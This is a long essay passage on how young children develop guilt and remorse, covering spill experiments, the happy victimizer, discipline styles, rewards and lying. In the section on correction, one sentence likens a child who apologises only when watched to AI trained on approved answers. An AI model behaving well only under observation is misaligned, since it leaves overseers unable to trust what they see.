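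None of these children had harmed the man, so the experiment concerns sympathy. The same researchers then made some children responsible for an accident, in a study of 64 three-year-olds and 64 two-year-olds (Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello, 2017, *Children's Intrinsic Motivation to Provide Help Themselves After Accidentally Harming Others*). A toy train carried a container of coloured water along a wooden track. A man asked for some water for his toy animals. Half of the children loaded the train and hit a button to start it, and the other half watched a second adult do this.

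The man had secretly altered the track so the train would fall over when it reached him. It spilled water over his play area, and he exclaimed that whoever had started the train had hit the button too hard. A paper towel lay within the child's reach. In half the cases, the child handed it to him and he thanked her. In the other half, another adult took the towel just as she reached for it and handed it over, and the man thanked that adult instead. The man wiped up the water in every case, so all the children had seen the problem solved before the final measurement.

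The scores below are average changes in pupil size over the whole episode, as a proportion of pupil size before the spill. A score of 0.07 means the pupils ended up 7% wider.

| Who spilled the water | Who handed over the towel | Three-year-olds | Two-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child | The child | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| The child | Another adult | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| An adult | The child | 0.02 | 0.03 |
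| An adult | Another adult | 0.03 | 0.03 |

As in the 2012 experiment, children who had only watched the spill were about equally calm whoever handed over the towel. Children who had caused it were calm if they had handed over the towel themselves, but remained aroused if someone else had.

The test that bears on guilt is the interaction, which tests whether the effect of who repaired the harm depends on who caused it. For the three-year-olds, p was .04, meaning that a pattern at least this strong would turn up about 4% of the time if there were no real effect. For the two-year-olds, p was .058, just above the conventional limit of .05. At both ages, handing over the towel made a difference of about 0.05 more to children who had caused the spill than to those who had watched, so the two p-values are not evidence that the ability appears between two and three. When the researchers combined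 the two groups, the interaction was clearer (p = .01), and they found no sign that it differed with age.

Still, the result is modest and the procedure was demanding. The researchers tested 89 three-year-olds and 109 two-year-olds to get 64 of each, and 24 of the two-year-olds dropped out because they did not want to take part. Other laboratories also need to repeat the experiment, because the children's outward behaviour did not support the difference found in their pupils. Those who had spilled the water went for the towel no faster than those who had watched. Too few children spoke for a proper analysis, and their comments showed no obvious difference between the two groups.

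### Guilt or a wish for credit

The spill experiment is close to a laboratory version of Bernard Williams's insurance test, since someone else has repaired the damage. The children who had caused the spill were still uneasy, so by that test they were treating it as more than a mess for someone to clear up.

In 2017, the children who had spilled the water remained aroused when someone else helped. The researchers took this as a sign of guilt, because a guilty person wants to make amends herself. But Hepach and colleagues had reasoned in 2012 that children who wanted credit would also remain aroused when someone else helped, so a wish for credit explains the 2017 result equally well.

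Hepach and colleagues can answer that bystanders in the same experiment did not mind who handed over the towel, so the children had no general desire for credit. That is a fair reply to the simplest version of the objection, but a child whom a man has just blamed for ruining his game needs credit in a way that a bystander does not. The researchers come close to admitting this when they propose that the children wanted to reconcile with the man, and that helping let them show good intentions and avoid seeming not to value the relationship.

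Reconciliation could mean being forgiven for spoiling the man's game, which Nora would want, or just getting him to stop being annoyed, which Ida would want. If another adult takes the towel, both children miss their chance, since the man has thanked somebody else and presumably still thinks that the child hit the button too hard. Their arousal would therefore persist, though for different reasons.

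An experiment could separate guilt from worry about what the man thinks of the child by changing what he believes. Suppose he wrongly thinks that another adult started the train, and that adult has already cleaned up and apologised. A child who was worried about his opinion of her now has nothing to gain by helping, but a child who felt guilty still has something to put right. Neither pupil study included a condition like this.

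Hepach and colleagues had better answers to some other explanations. The children were not reacting to an unfinished job, because everyone saw the water wiped up. The snatched towel alone doesn't explain their reaction either, because an adult also snatched it away from bystanders, who stayed calm. Two findings suggest that the children cared about the man and did not just want to clean up their own mess. In the 2016 experiment, three-year-olds made less effort to repair accidents that harmed nobody. Most of the children also gave the man the towel instead of wiping up the water themselves.

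Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, interpret that last detail differently. They suggest that toddlers hand over a towel to join in, because they enjoy doing things with adults and complying with their requests. Adults have encouraged them to take part in joint tasks since infancy. On this account, a child who spilled the water had already failed at one task the man gave her, so she was especially frustrated when another adult stopped her from doing the second. Comparing her with the bystanders does not rule this out, because they had failed at only one task.

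Their broader objection is that pupils also widen with attention, surprise, mental effort and holding something in memory, so a wide pupil shows that a child is aroused but not why. They point to another experiment by Hepach's group, in which two-year-olds could pick up any of 12 objects from the floor, only half of which the adult needed. Children with wider pupils were quicker to pick something up, but they were no more likely to start with an object the adult needed. Many kept going after they had collected all the useful ones, which looks more like a game than concern for what the adult was missing.

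Pletti and colleagues also object that adults in these studies prompted the children to help. In the spill experiment, the man said that the water had spilled, looked at the child, said he needed a towel and finally asked her for it. The average three-year-old took 11 to 14 seconds to reach for the towel on the first trial, and by then the man may well have been asking outright. To find out whether children respond to the person's need or to the invitation, Pletti and colleagues propose one condition in which the child can interact with the adult without helping, and another in which the adult asks for nothing.

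Pletti and colleagues claim that the 2017 result is direct evidence against the view that toddlers are moved by concern for others. If the children had cared only about the man's welfare, they would have relaxed once he had the towel. This is right about pure sympathy, but guilt involves more than the victim's welfare. In any account that separates guilt from sympathy, the person who did the harm has a reason to act that other people lack. Guilt therefore remains one possible explanation, and Pletti and colleagues mention it as something that might widen a child's pupils. Their strongest alternative is that the children were physiologically aroused by what might happen to themselves.

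Hepach still interprets the experiment as evidence of guilt. In their 2026 review, Nikolić and Hepach write that three-year-olds, and possibly two-year-olds, can recognise when they have done harm, and that this probably leads them to feel guilt and then repair the harm. They accept that physiological measures are not very specific, and that most research on these emotions in young children is correlational and comes from Western countries.

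Some newer experiments measure posture with a depth-sensing camera. Pupils widen in both pleasure and distress, but children tend to straighten up when they feel good and slump when they feel bad. Nikolić and Hepach describe one experiment in which two-year-olds stood taller when a person received help, whoever gave it. Five-year-olds stood taller only when they had given the help themselves, and more so when two adults were watching. This suggests that a general wish for credit becomes important in ordinary helping some time after the age of two, so it is less likely to explain what the youngest children did in the spill experiment. The result does not rule out the possibility that a child who has just been blamed acts out of worry about that blame.

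Posture is also an ambiguous sign of guilt. *Young children show negative emotions after failing to help others* compares children's reactions to letting someone else down with their reactions to missing a goal of their own. Nikolić and Hepach report some evidence that four- and five-year-olds slumped after both. A child who slumps might therefore feel that she has failed without feeling that she has wronged anyone.

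### The happy victimizer

In all of these mishaps, the child does harm by accident and gains nothing. Children give a very different impression when researchers ask them about someone who does harm on purpose and gets what he wanted. In a typical interview, a child hears about a boy who steals another child's sweets, and then says how the boy feels. Most four-year-olds say that he feels happy, even though they also say that stealing is wrong. Psychologists call this the happy victimizer phenomenon.

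Nunner-Winkler and Sodian made the first systematic study of the happy victimizer tendency in 1988. They found that 74% of four-year-olds expected a thief to feel good, compared with 40% of six-year-olds and 10% of eight-year-olds, as reported in *A Longitudinal Investigation of the Happy Victimizer Tendency in Childhood* (Jambon, Colasante and Malti, 2021). The younger children explained that the thief had got what he wanted. Later studies have mostly found the same decline, and children usually start to reliably expect a wrongdoer to feel bad, or to have mixed feelings, at around seven or eight.

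Three-year-olds seem to feel guilty about a spilled cup of water, while four-year-olds seem to see nothing to regret in theft, but this contrast may come partly from the interview. *The Development of Moral Emotion Expectancies and the Happy Victimizer Phenomenon* (Krettenauer, Malti and Sokol, 2008) reviews several criticisms of the interview. Young children tend to choose positive emotions in many kinds of tasks, and they rarely say everything they know unless pressed. When Arsenio and Kramer pressed children in a 1992 study, 66% of six-year-olds and 88% of eight-year-olds said the wrongdoer would also feel something bad. Most four-year-olds did not, even after the interviewer pointed out the victim's sadness.

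The standard question is also about somebody else. A child might reasonably assume that a thief is pleased with the result because he chose to steal. Her answer would then reveal nothing about her own conscience. In 2003, Keller and colleagues asked children how they themselves would feel, and the children gave fewer happy answers. Even so, more than half of the five- and six-year-olds said that they would feel good.

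Until recently, nearly all of the evidence came from comparing children of different ages at a single time. Jambon and colleagues instead interviewed the same Canadian children at about four, five and six. The study began with 150 children, and 123 remained at the end. The children imagined stealing a chocolate bar from another child's bag and, in a second story, pushing a child out of a queue to get the last lollipop. For each story, they said how they would feel and why. A child counted as a happy victimizer in a story if they expected to feel good for a selfish reason, such as loving chocolate, and did not also expect to feel bad for reasons of fairness or concern for the victim.

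Among four-year-olds with usable answers, 58% were happy victimizers in at least one story. The share fell to about 45% at five and 32% at six. The figure for four-year-olds is the least certain, because a fifth of them gave no answer that the researchers could code. Jambon and colleagues object to treating the pattern as a normal stage that every preschooler goes through, since a sizeable share of the four-year-olds did not fit it.

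They also tested two explanations for the pattern. Young children may not care enough about the victim, or they may care but have trouble setting aside the thought of the sweets long enough to think about the victim. Parents and other caregivers rated each four-year-old's sympathy and self-control. More sympathetic children gave fewer happy answers at four, but their answers did not change any faster afterwards. Children with more self-control began at the same level as others and then changed faster. Both correlations were weak, at about 0.2, and caregivers' ratings are an indirect measure. But an earlier experiment also supports the second explanation. When researchers made four- to seven-year-olds wait before answering, fewer of them said they would be happy.

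Nunner-Winkler and Sodian thought that children first learn moral rules as information. A four-year-old knows that people must not steal, much as she knows which side of the road cars drive on, but she does not yet feel bound by the rule, so she does not feel bad about breaking it. If they are right, children can give correct answers about right and wrong for years before those answers affect what they expect to feel. Krettenauer and colleagues think it is too soon to accept this, partly because answering the test question takes a good deal of reasoning about the wrongdoer's mind.

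Another distinction they make helps reconcile the interviews with the staged mishaps. Sudden guilt can push a child to act without reflecting, whereas expected guilt has to enter her thinking before she acts. A four-year-old girl might be miserable when she sees Sam's face after knocking over his tower, yet not foresee that misery when she imagines pushing someone for a lollipop. The two kinds of study also differ in what the child stands to gain. Children in the train experiment got nothing for spilling the water, so there was no pleasure for guilt to compete with.

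The psychologist Paul Harris has suggested that children stop expecting wrongdoers to be happy once they internalise an audience and begin to see their own acts as an observer would. Krettenauer and colleagues cite a study that gives this some support. In that study, when the story included an onlooker who approved or disapproved, children's ideas about the wrongdoer's feelings depended on how they imagined others would judge him. But a child who imagines a disapproving adult, as an older Ida might, does not necessarily care more about the owner of the sweets, so this is still far from remorse.

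The scoring used by Jambon and colleagues cannot distinguish these cases, because they designed it to answer a different question. Children who expected to feel bad scored zero for happy victimizing, whether their reason was that the other child would be sad or that the teacher would be angry. By the age of six, about two-thirds of the children scored zero on both stories, and that group could include many children like Ida.

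## Why correction can teach the apology without the lesson

Suppose Nora and Ida each hurt someone or spoil something ten times in a month, eight times in front of an adult and twice with no adult near. Nora's rule is to say sorry and put things right every time, while Ida's is to say sorry only when an adult is watching. Their teacher wants to encourage apologies, so she praises every one she hears.

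At the end of the month each girl has earned praise eight times. Their rules call for different behaviour only in the two hidden cases, which the teacher cannot praise or correct because she doesn't know about them. A child who learned only from praise would have no reason to prefer either rule. If she also disliked effort, she would have a small reason to prefer Ida's. Warmer praise would make no difference, since both girls would get it. Praising repair instead of words wouldn't help either, because Ida would then pick up blocks whenever the teacher was watching. Developers who train AI on approved answers face the same ambiguity.

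The obvious remedy is to discover some of the hidden harms and punish the child for them. We can see what that would do by imagining that she gains one point each time an adult praises her and loses four each time an adult punishes her.

| What the child does | Adults never find the hidden harms | Adults find one, and punish only a child who did nothing about it | Adults punish every hidden harm they learn of |
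|---|---|---|---|
| Nora puts things right whenever she has hurt someone | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Ida apologises whenever an adult is watching | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Ida does the same, but has learned to hide the evidence | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If adults punish only neglect, discovering it occasionally is enough to make Nora's rule score better than Ida's original one, as they hoped. But it also makes hiding the evidence score as well as putting things right. If they punish the harm itself, Nora scores worst, because she reveals the harm both times by going to Sam and owning up. The numbers are invented and apply only if Ida hides things perfectly. A clumsier Ida would score lower, though she would still have a reason to get better at hiding.

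Real children learn from much more than praise and punishment. They can see Sam's face, and they do not start out neutral between the two rules. According to *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), toddlers, unlike preschoolers and adults, help whether or not anyone is watching, and they will even help a person who hasn't noticed she needs it. A two-year-old may therefore begin closer to Nora's rule than to Ida's, and correction could strengthen or weaken that tendency. Adults can also tell the child why the act was wrong.

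### Explaining the harm

In the 1960s the psychologist Martin Hoffman began comparing three ways parents discipline children. In power assertion, the parent uses force, threats or the loss of a privilege. In withdrawal of love, the parent turns away from the child or says, "I don't like you when you behave like that." In induction, the parent explains to the child how her act affected the other person. A teacher using induction might tell Ida that Sam is crying because she knocked down the tower he spent all morning building.

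Hoffman proposed a reason why induction should work best. Any discipline has to upset the child a little, or she will ignore it. If it upsets her too much, she becomes frightened or angry and thinks about what will happen to her. An explanation given with moderate firmness directs her attention to Sam, and his distress arouses her sympathy. When she also understands that she caused it, the sympathy turns into guilt. After many such episodes, she remembers what adults told her about other people's feelings but forgets who told her and when, so the thought eventually seems to be her own.

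This would give the child information that praise does not. An explanation draws the child's attention to Sam, who is hurt all ten times, while a threat draws it to the adult, who is present for only eight of them.

But a child can also learn an explanation as a script. Hamid, the Swedish schoolboy with the scissors, answered his teacher's warning with a solemn "I know". Ida could learn to say "Sam is sad because I broke his tower" as easily as she learned to say "sorry". Hoffman's mechanism depends on the explanation making her feel something for Sam, and a teacher can't be sure that it has just from hearing her repeat it.

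The early evidence partly supported Hoffman's theory. In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein reported on American seventh-graders, whose guilt they assessed partly by having them finish stories about a child who had done wrong. Middle-class children whose mothers often used induction and seldom asserted power tended to show more advanced moral development. Withdrawal of love was only occasionally related to moral development. They found few such links for fathers or in working-class families. If induction works through something as basic as sympathy, it is not obvious why its effects should be confined to middle-class mothers.

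More recent observations suggest how large the effect of power assertion is. Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, followed 108 children in Iowa from 14 to 45 months of age. They scored how much power the mothers used, then tested whether the children kept their mothers' rules when left alone. The strongest correlation between the two was –0.32, at 45 months, which accounts for about a tenth of the differences between children in keeping the rules.

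All of these findings are correlations, and a child's behaviour also affects how her parents treat her. A mother has little need to shout at a daughter who cries at a mild rebuke, but she may resort to threats with a son who ignores three explanations. Hoffman answered this objection in *Moral internalization, parental power, and the nature of parent-child interaction* (1975). He argued that parents constrain children far more than the reverse, so a child's internalised standards are more likely to result from discipline than to cause it.

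That is a reasonable argument about which influence is larger, but the other one still matters. Kochanska's research group has found that two aspects of temperament matter a great deal, fearfulness and effortful control (the ability to hold back a first impulse and do something else). Kochanska and Aksan (2006) review three long-term studies of about 100 families each in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, and trace differences in young children's consciences to both temperament and upbringing. They think gentle discipline based on explanation helps, but a timid child and a bold one may need different amounts of it.

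### Willing and grudging compliance

Kochanska distinguishes committed compliance, where a child obeys in a way that suggests they have adopted the rule, from situational compliance, where the child obeys only as long as someone keeps after them. The distinction resembles the one between Nora and Ida, except that both kinds of compliance happen in front of the mother, so the researchers had to tell them apart by the child's manner.

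In the Iowa study, mothers asked their children to put away a large pile of toys and, in another room, told them not to touch a shelf of very attractive ones. Compliance counted as committed if a child went from one heap to the next without reminders and clapped when a toy landed in the basket, or looked at the forbidden shelf, said "no touch" and turned away. It counted as situational if a child tidied half-heartedly, or let go of a forbidden toy but soon drifted back to the shelf.

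The mothers then withdrew, leaving each child unsupervised with the forbidden toys for eight minutes and, from 33 months, also alone for five minutes to finish tidying. Kochanska and colleagues calculated 24 correlations between committed compliance and keeping the rules when alone. Of these, 23 were positive and 12 were statistically significant. The same 24 calculations for situational compliance produced no significant positive correlations and two negative ones. *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience* (Kochanska, Aksan and Koenig, 1995), an earlier study of 99 children, had also found that committed compliance in toddlers predicted internalisation at preschool age, while situational compliance did not.

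So two children who say "yes, Mummy" equally promptly may behave differently once their mother leaves. But the intention behind compliance can be hard to judge, as *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* points out, and fear may have affected some of the scores. More fearful children showed more committed compliance with the prohibition, but not with the request to tidy up. As with the staged mishaps, a frightened child might do well on both measures. When Kochanska and colleagues tested the link, they allowed for the mothers' use of power and the children's interest in the toys, but not for fearfulness.

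Children who willingly left the toys alone were also no more likely than others to tidy willingly. By 45 months, committed compliance made up 85% of the scored behaviour around the forbidden shelf but only 29% during the tidying. Rebuilding someone's tower is much more like tidying than like leaving toys alone, so a child could wholeheartedly accept that she mustn't run through other people's games and still leave the blocks on the floor after she has done it.

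Keeping a rule when no one is watching is also different from caring about a person. Kochanska and Aksan describe an analysis that measured how upset children were after causing damage or hurting someone, and how well they kept rules when unobserved. The measures fell into two groups, one for emotion and one for conduct, which were only moderately correlated. Some children evidently keep rules well without getting very upset when they cause harm, and others get upset but keep rules badly.

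Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, divides the motives for following a rule more finely, on a scale of how far people experience the rule as their own. *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui* applies the scale to a traditional Chinese primer that tells children to accept their parents' admonitions compliantly. Under external regulation, a child obeys to avoid punishment or reprimand. Under introjected regulation, she monitors herself and obeys to avoid feeling ashamed, guilty or unworthy as a daughter. Under identified regulation, she understands why the conduct matters and endorses it. The next level is full integration of the rule with her other values.

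At four, Ida acts under external regulation. Later, when she apologises even in an empty room, she has reached introjection. She has internalised the teacher's disapproval without developing any concern for Sam.

Hoffman regarded guilt as the main thing that good discipline produces, but on the theory's scale, a child who obeys to avoid guilt is only partway to making the rule her own. The two accounts can both be right because they describe different feelings. Hoffman meant guilt about what happened to Sam, whereas introjected guilt is about whether the child is still good, which makes it closer to shame. The far end of the scale isn't remorse either. A child could fully endorse the principle that people should apologise, and act on it, in a way that Raimond Gaita would say leaves out the person she hurt.

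Deci and Ryan's theory predicts that children adopt rules more readily when adults support their autonomy, for instance by giving reasons and some choice. Laurin and Joussemet (2017) tested this with 102 two-year-olds, 85 of whom came back at three and a half. As in Iowa, the children had to tidy up and to leave a toy alone. Those whose parents had supported their autonomy at two became more committed in their compliance over the next year and a half, while those whose parents had been controlling became less so. The researchers accounted for how committed each child was at the start, so the result is harder to explain by easy toddlers having relaxed parents. But a difficult temperament might not fully show itself until later, and the study did not assign parents to a style.

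### What rewards do to helping

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which treatment each child gets. The best-known one on early helping is Warneken and Tomasello's *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008). An adult sat at a desk, dropped a pen or a paper ball, and strained to reach it. The researchers randomly assigned each child to one of three responses for picking it up. Some children got a toy cube that they could drop into a machine to make it jingle. The adult held out the cube while reaching for the object and said, "For this, you get a cube." Others got warm thanks and praise. With the rest, the adult took the object and carried on without a word.

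After a child had helped five times, the rewards and praise stopped. The adult dropped things nine more times while the child played with a box of musical instruments that lit up. Thirty-six children reached this stage, 12 from each group. Those who had heard nothing helped on 89% of the trials, those who had heard praise on 81%, and those who had received cubes on 53%. Only two children stopped helping altogether, and both had received cubes.

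Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. A child who enjoys doing something begins to see it as a means of getting a reward, and loses interest when the reward ends. *A New Look at Children's Prosocial Motivation* (Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello, 2013) describes a 1973 experiment in which an expected reward reduced children's interest in drawing, but a surprise reward afterwards did not.

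The helping experiment makes it less plausible that toddlers help only for what they can get, but it is weaker evidence about apologies. The rewarded children had just seen an adult stop rewarding them without explanation, so they may have felt cheated by her and might have helped someone else as readily as ever. Hepach and colleagues note that nobody had tested this, and that the children might still have wanted credit for helping. Adults also usually reward apologies with approval, seldom with toys, and praise did not detectably reduce helping in this experiment, since the gap between 81% and 89% could easily have arisen by chance in groups of 12.

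Other studies have found similar effects with different tasks. Warneken and Tomasello mention a 1989 experiment in which rewards reduced later helping among children aged 6 to 12, and *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) extends the finding to giving up something of one's own. An attempt to repeat the helping experiment itself, in Zapata's Colombian thesis *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), had a less clear result. Zapata used the design with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. Zapata considers this consistent with the original experiment, which found that rewarded toddlers helped less often, though ten of the twelve still helped at least some of the time. A count of children who stopped entirely cannot confirm or refute that finding.

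### Punishment and lying

The psychologists Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee studied three- and four-year-olds at two private schools in one West African neighbourhood. At one school, according to the University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011), teachers routinely beat children with a stick, slapped their heads or pinched them in front of the others, for offences as small as forgetting a pencil. At the other, teachers scolded children, gave them time-outs, and sent them to the principal for anything serious.

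A local experimenter played a guessing game with each child, told the child not to peek at a toy, and left the room. Most children at both schools peeked. Church, who writes about family life for the University of Florida, reports that when the experimenter came back and asked, 94% of the peekers at the punitive school lied about it, compared with 54% at the other school. The children at the punitive school also lied better. When asked what the toy was, they gave a wrong answer on purpose or pretended not to know, while liars from the other school tended to blurt out its name. Talwar and Lee judged the punitive school's liars to be as skilled as the six- and seven-year-old liars in earlier research.

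Most of these children peeked when they were alone, so daily beatings had not taught them to keep the rule, but the beatings had apparently taught them to lie about breaking it. The invented Ida learns to hide the evidence for a similar reason. But the study compared only two schools, so something else that differed between them might be the cause. Families who chose the stricter school may also have been stricter at home. A child who is used to beatings also has more to fear from a stranger's question, so her answer may not show how honest she is with people she trusts.

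In a later experiment, *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2015), Talwar's group gave 372 children aged four to eight a similar temptation and varied what they expected to happen to them. According to McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn’t work*, 251 peeked and about two-thirds of those lied. Children who had first heard that the experimenter would be happy if they told the truth told it more often than children who had heard no appeal. Telling children that they would be happy with themselves if they told the truth worked better when they expected no punishment.

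The success of the first appeal makes the role of approval harder to judge. A child who owns up to please the experimenter has told the truth, which is what most adults want at that moment. But she did it for the same reason as Ida, so it is hard to know what she would do with an adult who didn't care whether she told the truth.

Two long-term studies suggest how punishment might keep such a pattern going. The National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026) reports that in 302 families, harsh punishment at age seven predicted more deception at eight, and deception at eight predicted harsher punishment at nine. This supports both Hoffman and his critics, because parents and children influenced each other. In the other study, of 479 families, children who had stricter and more controlling fathers at four and a half were more likely to cheat in a dart game at six. They also tended to be more self-critical.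 The researchers think such children cheat because they feel they can't risk making a mistake, which again suggests shame more than guilt.

### The case for practising the form

None of this shows that adults should wait for a child to feel sorry before asking her to apologize. On one old view, the feeling comes from the practice. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just things, as builders learn to build by building. He thought that nobody is born with the right dispositions or acquires them by listening to arguments. A child has to act well before she can understand why, and a good upbringing gets her to do so often enough that it becomes second nature.

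Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, was less optimistic about what children start with. He thought people are naturally selfish, and he compared them to crooked wood that a craftsman must steam and bend straight. In his view, ritual does much of this shaping. His main example is mourning, where the rites set how long and in what way people grieve. They keep people mourning who would otherwise forget the dead by evening, and they set an end for those who would otherwise never stop.

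Prompting an apology might work on a four-year-old in the same way. Without the prompt, she would glance at Sam and run on. Having to apologize makes her stop and face him for several seconds, and in that time she may notice that he is crying and that he stops when she hands him a block. On this view, the prompt gives her the experience Hoffman wanted an explanation to provide, without requiring her to follow an argument.

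Developmental research offers some support. Kochanska proposed that willing compliance changes how a child sees herself: a girl who keeps doing as her mother asks comes to think of herself as well behaved, and then acts accordingly. *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization* tested this with 74 children and found support only among the boys, in how they had responded to prohibitions. In *From compliance to self‐regulation*, a study of 1,364 American children, self-regulation developed from situational compliance to committed compliance and then beyond it. If that is the usual order, grudging obedience at two might be an early stage of conscience rather than an alternative to it. Even Kochanska and colleagues call situational compliance before the age of two a developmental achievement, because the child is at least somewhat willing to cooperate.

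The reward experiments also count against this view less than they seem to. Warneken and Tomasello point out that a reward can undermine only a motive the child already has, and they excluded toddlers who never helped. They allow that material rewards might benefit children with very little inclination to help, and that shy children may need encouragement. Similarly, prompting a child who never goes near the person she has hurt risks little, because she has shown little motive that a prompt could undermine.

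Defenders of prompting also argue that a prompted apology teaches a child what she owes, whether or not the feeling follows later. If she knocks over Sam's tower, she learns that she owes him an apology, and Sam gets the acknowledgement he deserves whatever she feels. Most four-year-olds know that stealing is wrong and still expect a thief to feel happy. If adults waited for the right feelings to develop, children would go for years without doing what they already know they should, and other children would suffer for it.

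These are good reasons for prompting apologies, but they leave open what a child is practising, and people get better at whatever they practise. In the eight harms that adults see, Nora practises responding to Sam's distress and Ida practises responding to the teacher's glance, and both get more fluent. Aristotle points out that a person can produce a grammatical sentence at somebody else's suggestion without knowing grammar. To act as a just person does, he says, someone must know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake, and do it from a settled character. He also held that upbringing has to teach children to take pleasure and feel pain in the right things, not just to behave correctly.

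Xunzi scorned learning that goes in at the ear and comes out at the mouth, because the four inches between them are hardly enough to improve a whole body. Both philosophers were defending practice under a teacher who cares about what the pupil attends to and enjoys. Their views give little support to an adult who calls "say sorry" from across the room and then stops paying attention.

The two views therefore disagree less over whether to prompt an apology than over what a prompt achieves by itself. The Iowa findings give some reason to doubt that it achieves much, because children's willing compliance did not carry over even from leaving toys alone to putting them away. But those children were following their mothers' rules about toys, and no one had asked them to apologise.

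### What would decide between them

The studies of discipline mostly compare families who chose their own methods, and the experiments mostly concern helping or lying. To decide between the two views, researchers would have to assign the methods themselves and then look for remorse. They could randomly assign preschool classes to one of four ways of handling the same small harms for several months. Teachers would only ask for an apology in some classes, only explain what had happened to the victim in others, and do both in a third group. In the remaining classes, teachers would give the children equal attention but only comfort the victim. The researchers would first measure each child's fearfulness and effortful control, to check later whether a method suited only some temperaments.

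The final test would have to be held out, meaning that its situations are unlike those in training. If the teachers had dealt with broken towers in the classroom, the test might involve a stranger's drawing in another building. Each child would be alone when the damage happened and could mend it, but doing so would mean giving up something enjoyable. The owner would blame the wind, so the child would be in no trouble.

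If practising apologies produces remorse, children whose teachers only asked for apologies should mend the drawing more often than children whose teachers only comforted the victim. The difference should also grow over the months, since habits take time to form. If prompting alone teaches only the performance, those children should apologise more in front of adults but mend the drawing no more often than anyone else. Hoffman's theory predicts that explanation alone would work better than prompting alone. Xunzi would presumably expect the classes that got both to do best.

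A null result would be harder to interpret, because Aristotle was thinking of an entire upbringing and a few months of practice may be too short to test his view. Researchers could return to the same children at seven or eight, when most children expect a wrongdoer to feel bad. If children in the comfort-only classes mended the drawing most often, that would count against everybody's advice, because it would suggest that the adults had done best by looking after Sam and letting the other child watch.

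## How well people tell genuine remorse from performed remorse

If a teacher could tell that Nora was sorry and Ida was not, she could praise only Nora's apology and ask Ida what Sam needed. Adults often make judgments like this, usually from a face and a few words. Psychologists have tested how accurate such judgments are, although most of their research on adults concerns lies in general.

### How children judge apologies

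Young children mostly believe an apology. In *When the happy victimizer says sorry*, Smith, Chen and Harris (2010) told children aged four to nine about wrongdoers who apologised or did not. When the wrongdoer did not apologise, the children gave the usual happy victimizer answer and expected him to feel good about what he had gained. When he apologised, they said that he felt bad and that the victim felt better. They said so even when the exchange did not include the word "sorry", so they were not just reacting to the word. They seemed to assume that people who apologise feel sorry.

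The youngest children find signs of guilt harder to interpret when there is no apology. In *Young Children's Responses to Guilt Displays* (2011), Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello found that five-year-olds drew conclusions about a wrongdoer who looked guilty. Four-year-olds did not, but they did distinguish between someone who explicitly apologised and someone who didn't.

Children judge an apology partly by how it came about. In the first study of *Say You're Sorry*, Smith and colleagues asked 40 children aged four to nine about a spontaneous apology and one that the wrongdoer gave willingly after a prompt. The children thought that both conveyed remorse and soothed the victim, so they did not hold the prompt against the wrongdoer. The second study compared a willing apology with a coerced one. The 25 older children, aged seven to nine, thought that the coerced apology conveyed less remorse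 and that the child who gave it was less nice. The 25 younger children, aged four to six, expected the victim to feel worse after a coerced apology but did not clearly conclude that the wrongdoer was less sorry.

Craig Smith reports in The Conversation that 90% of the children thought the victim would feel better after the willing apology, and 22% thought so after the coerced one. But the researchers had made the coercion obvious by having an adult in the story insist, "You need to say you're sorry!" The children had to work out what this pressure implied, but did not have to detect reluctance in a face or voice. Ida apologises before anyone has to insist, so a child could do perfectly on this test and still believe her.

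A less obvious clue is whether anyone is watching. In *Children's Sensitivity to the Ulterior Motives behind Apologies* (Drell, Sampson and Jaswal, 2017), 48 children heard about two girls who each accidentally sent sand into a friend's eyes. Both girls ran over to say sorry, one after seeing that everyone was watching and the other after seeing that nobody was. Ten-year-olds thought the girl who apologised in private was nicer and that her apology would do more for the victim. Six-year-olds had no clear preference. This suggests that by the age of ten, children can consider whether anyone was watching when they judge an apology, at least when this is stated in a story.

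Children respond differently when they are the victims than when they hear stories. In *Making Amends*, Drell and Jaswal (2016) first asked 16 six- and seven-year-olds to imagine that someone had knocked over their tower. The children predicted that they would feel better and share more after a spontaneous apology or an offer to make up for the damage than after a prompted apology or no apology. The researchers then knocked over the towers of 64 children. According to the University of Virginia's *'Sorry' Doesn't Heal Children's Hurt, But It Mends Relations*, each child built a tower of plastic cups alongside an adult. When the tower was nearly finished, the adult asked to borrow a cup and knocked the tower over.

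The children felt better only when the adult helped them rebuild. Those who got an apology felt as bad as those who got nothing, but they later gave the adult more stickers, even if she had apologised only after a prompt. Drell thinks they took the apology as a signal that the adult felt bad and might not do it again. They may also have learned that people are supposed to be generous after an apology, whatever they think of it.

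Apologies do sometimes comfort children. In *He Didn't Want Me to Feel Sad*, children aged four to seven expected another child to share some stickers, but the other child kept them all. Those who then received an apology reported feeling better than those who did not. Missing out on stickers may hurt less than losing a tower they have just built, which could make it easier for an apology to help.

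Children and adults both respond to whether a person repeats an offence after expressing remorse. Waddington, Jensen and Köymen (2022), in *Boundaries of apologies*, found that five- and six-year-olds avoided someone who committed the same offence again and gave the same apology. According to *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another*, adults judge a person who expresses guilt and then repeats the act as more hypocritical than one who expresses shame and then does the same, apparently because they expect people who feel guilty to change.

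### What performed remorse looks like

Observers often have to judge remorse by looking and listening, before they can see how the person behaves later. UBC Okanagan News' *Crocodile tears* describes a study, led by the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke, of whether false remorse looks different from genuine remorse. The researchers filmed 31 Canadian undergraduates talking about wrongs they had really done, with either genuine or made-up remorse. They then coded nearly 300,000 frames for seven emotions, treating the upper and lower halves of the face separately.

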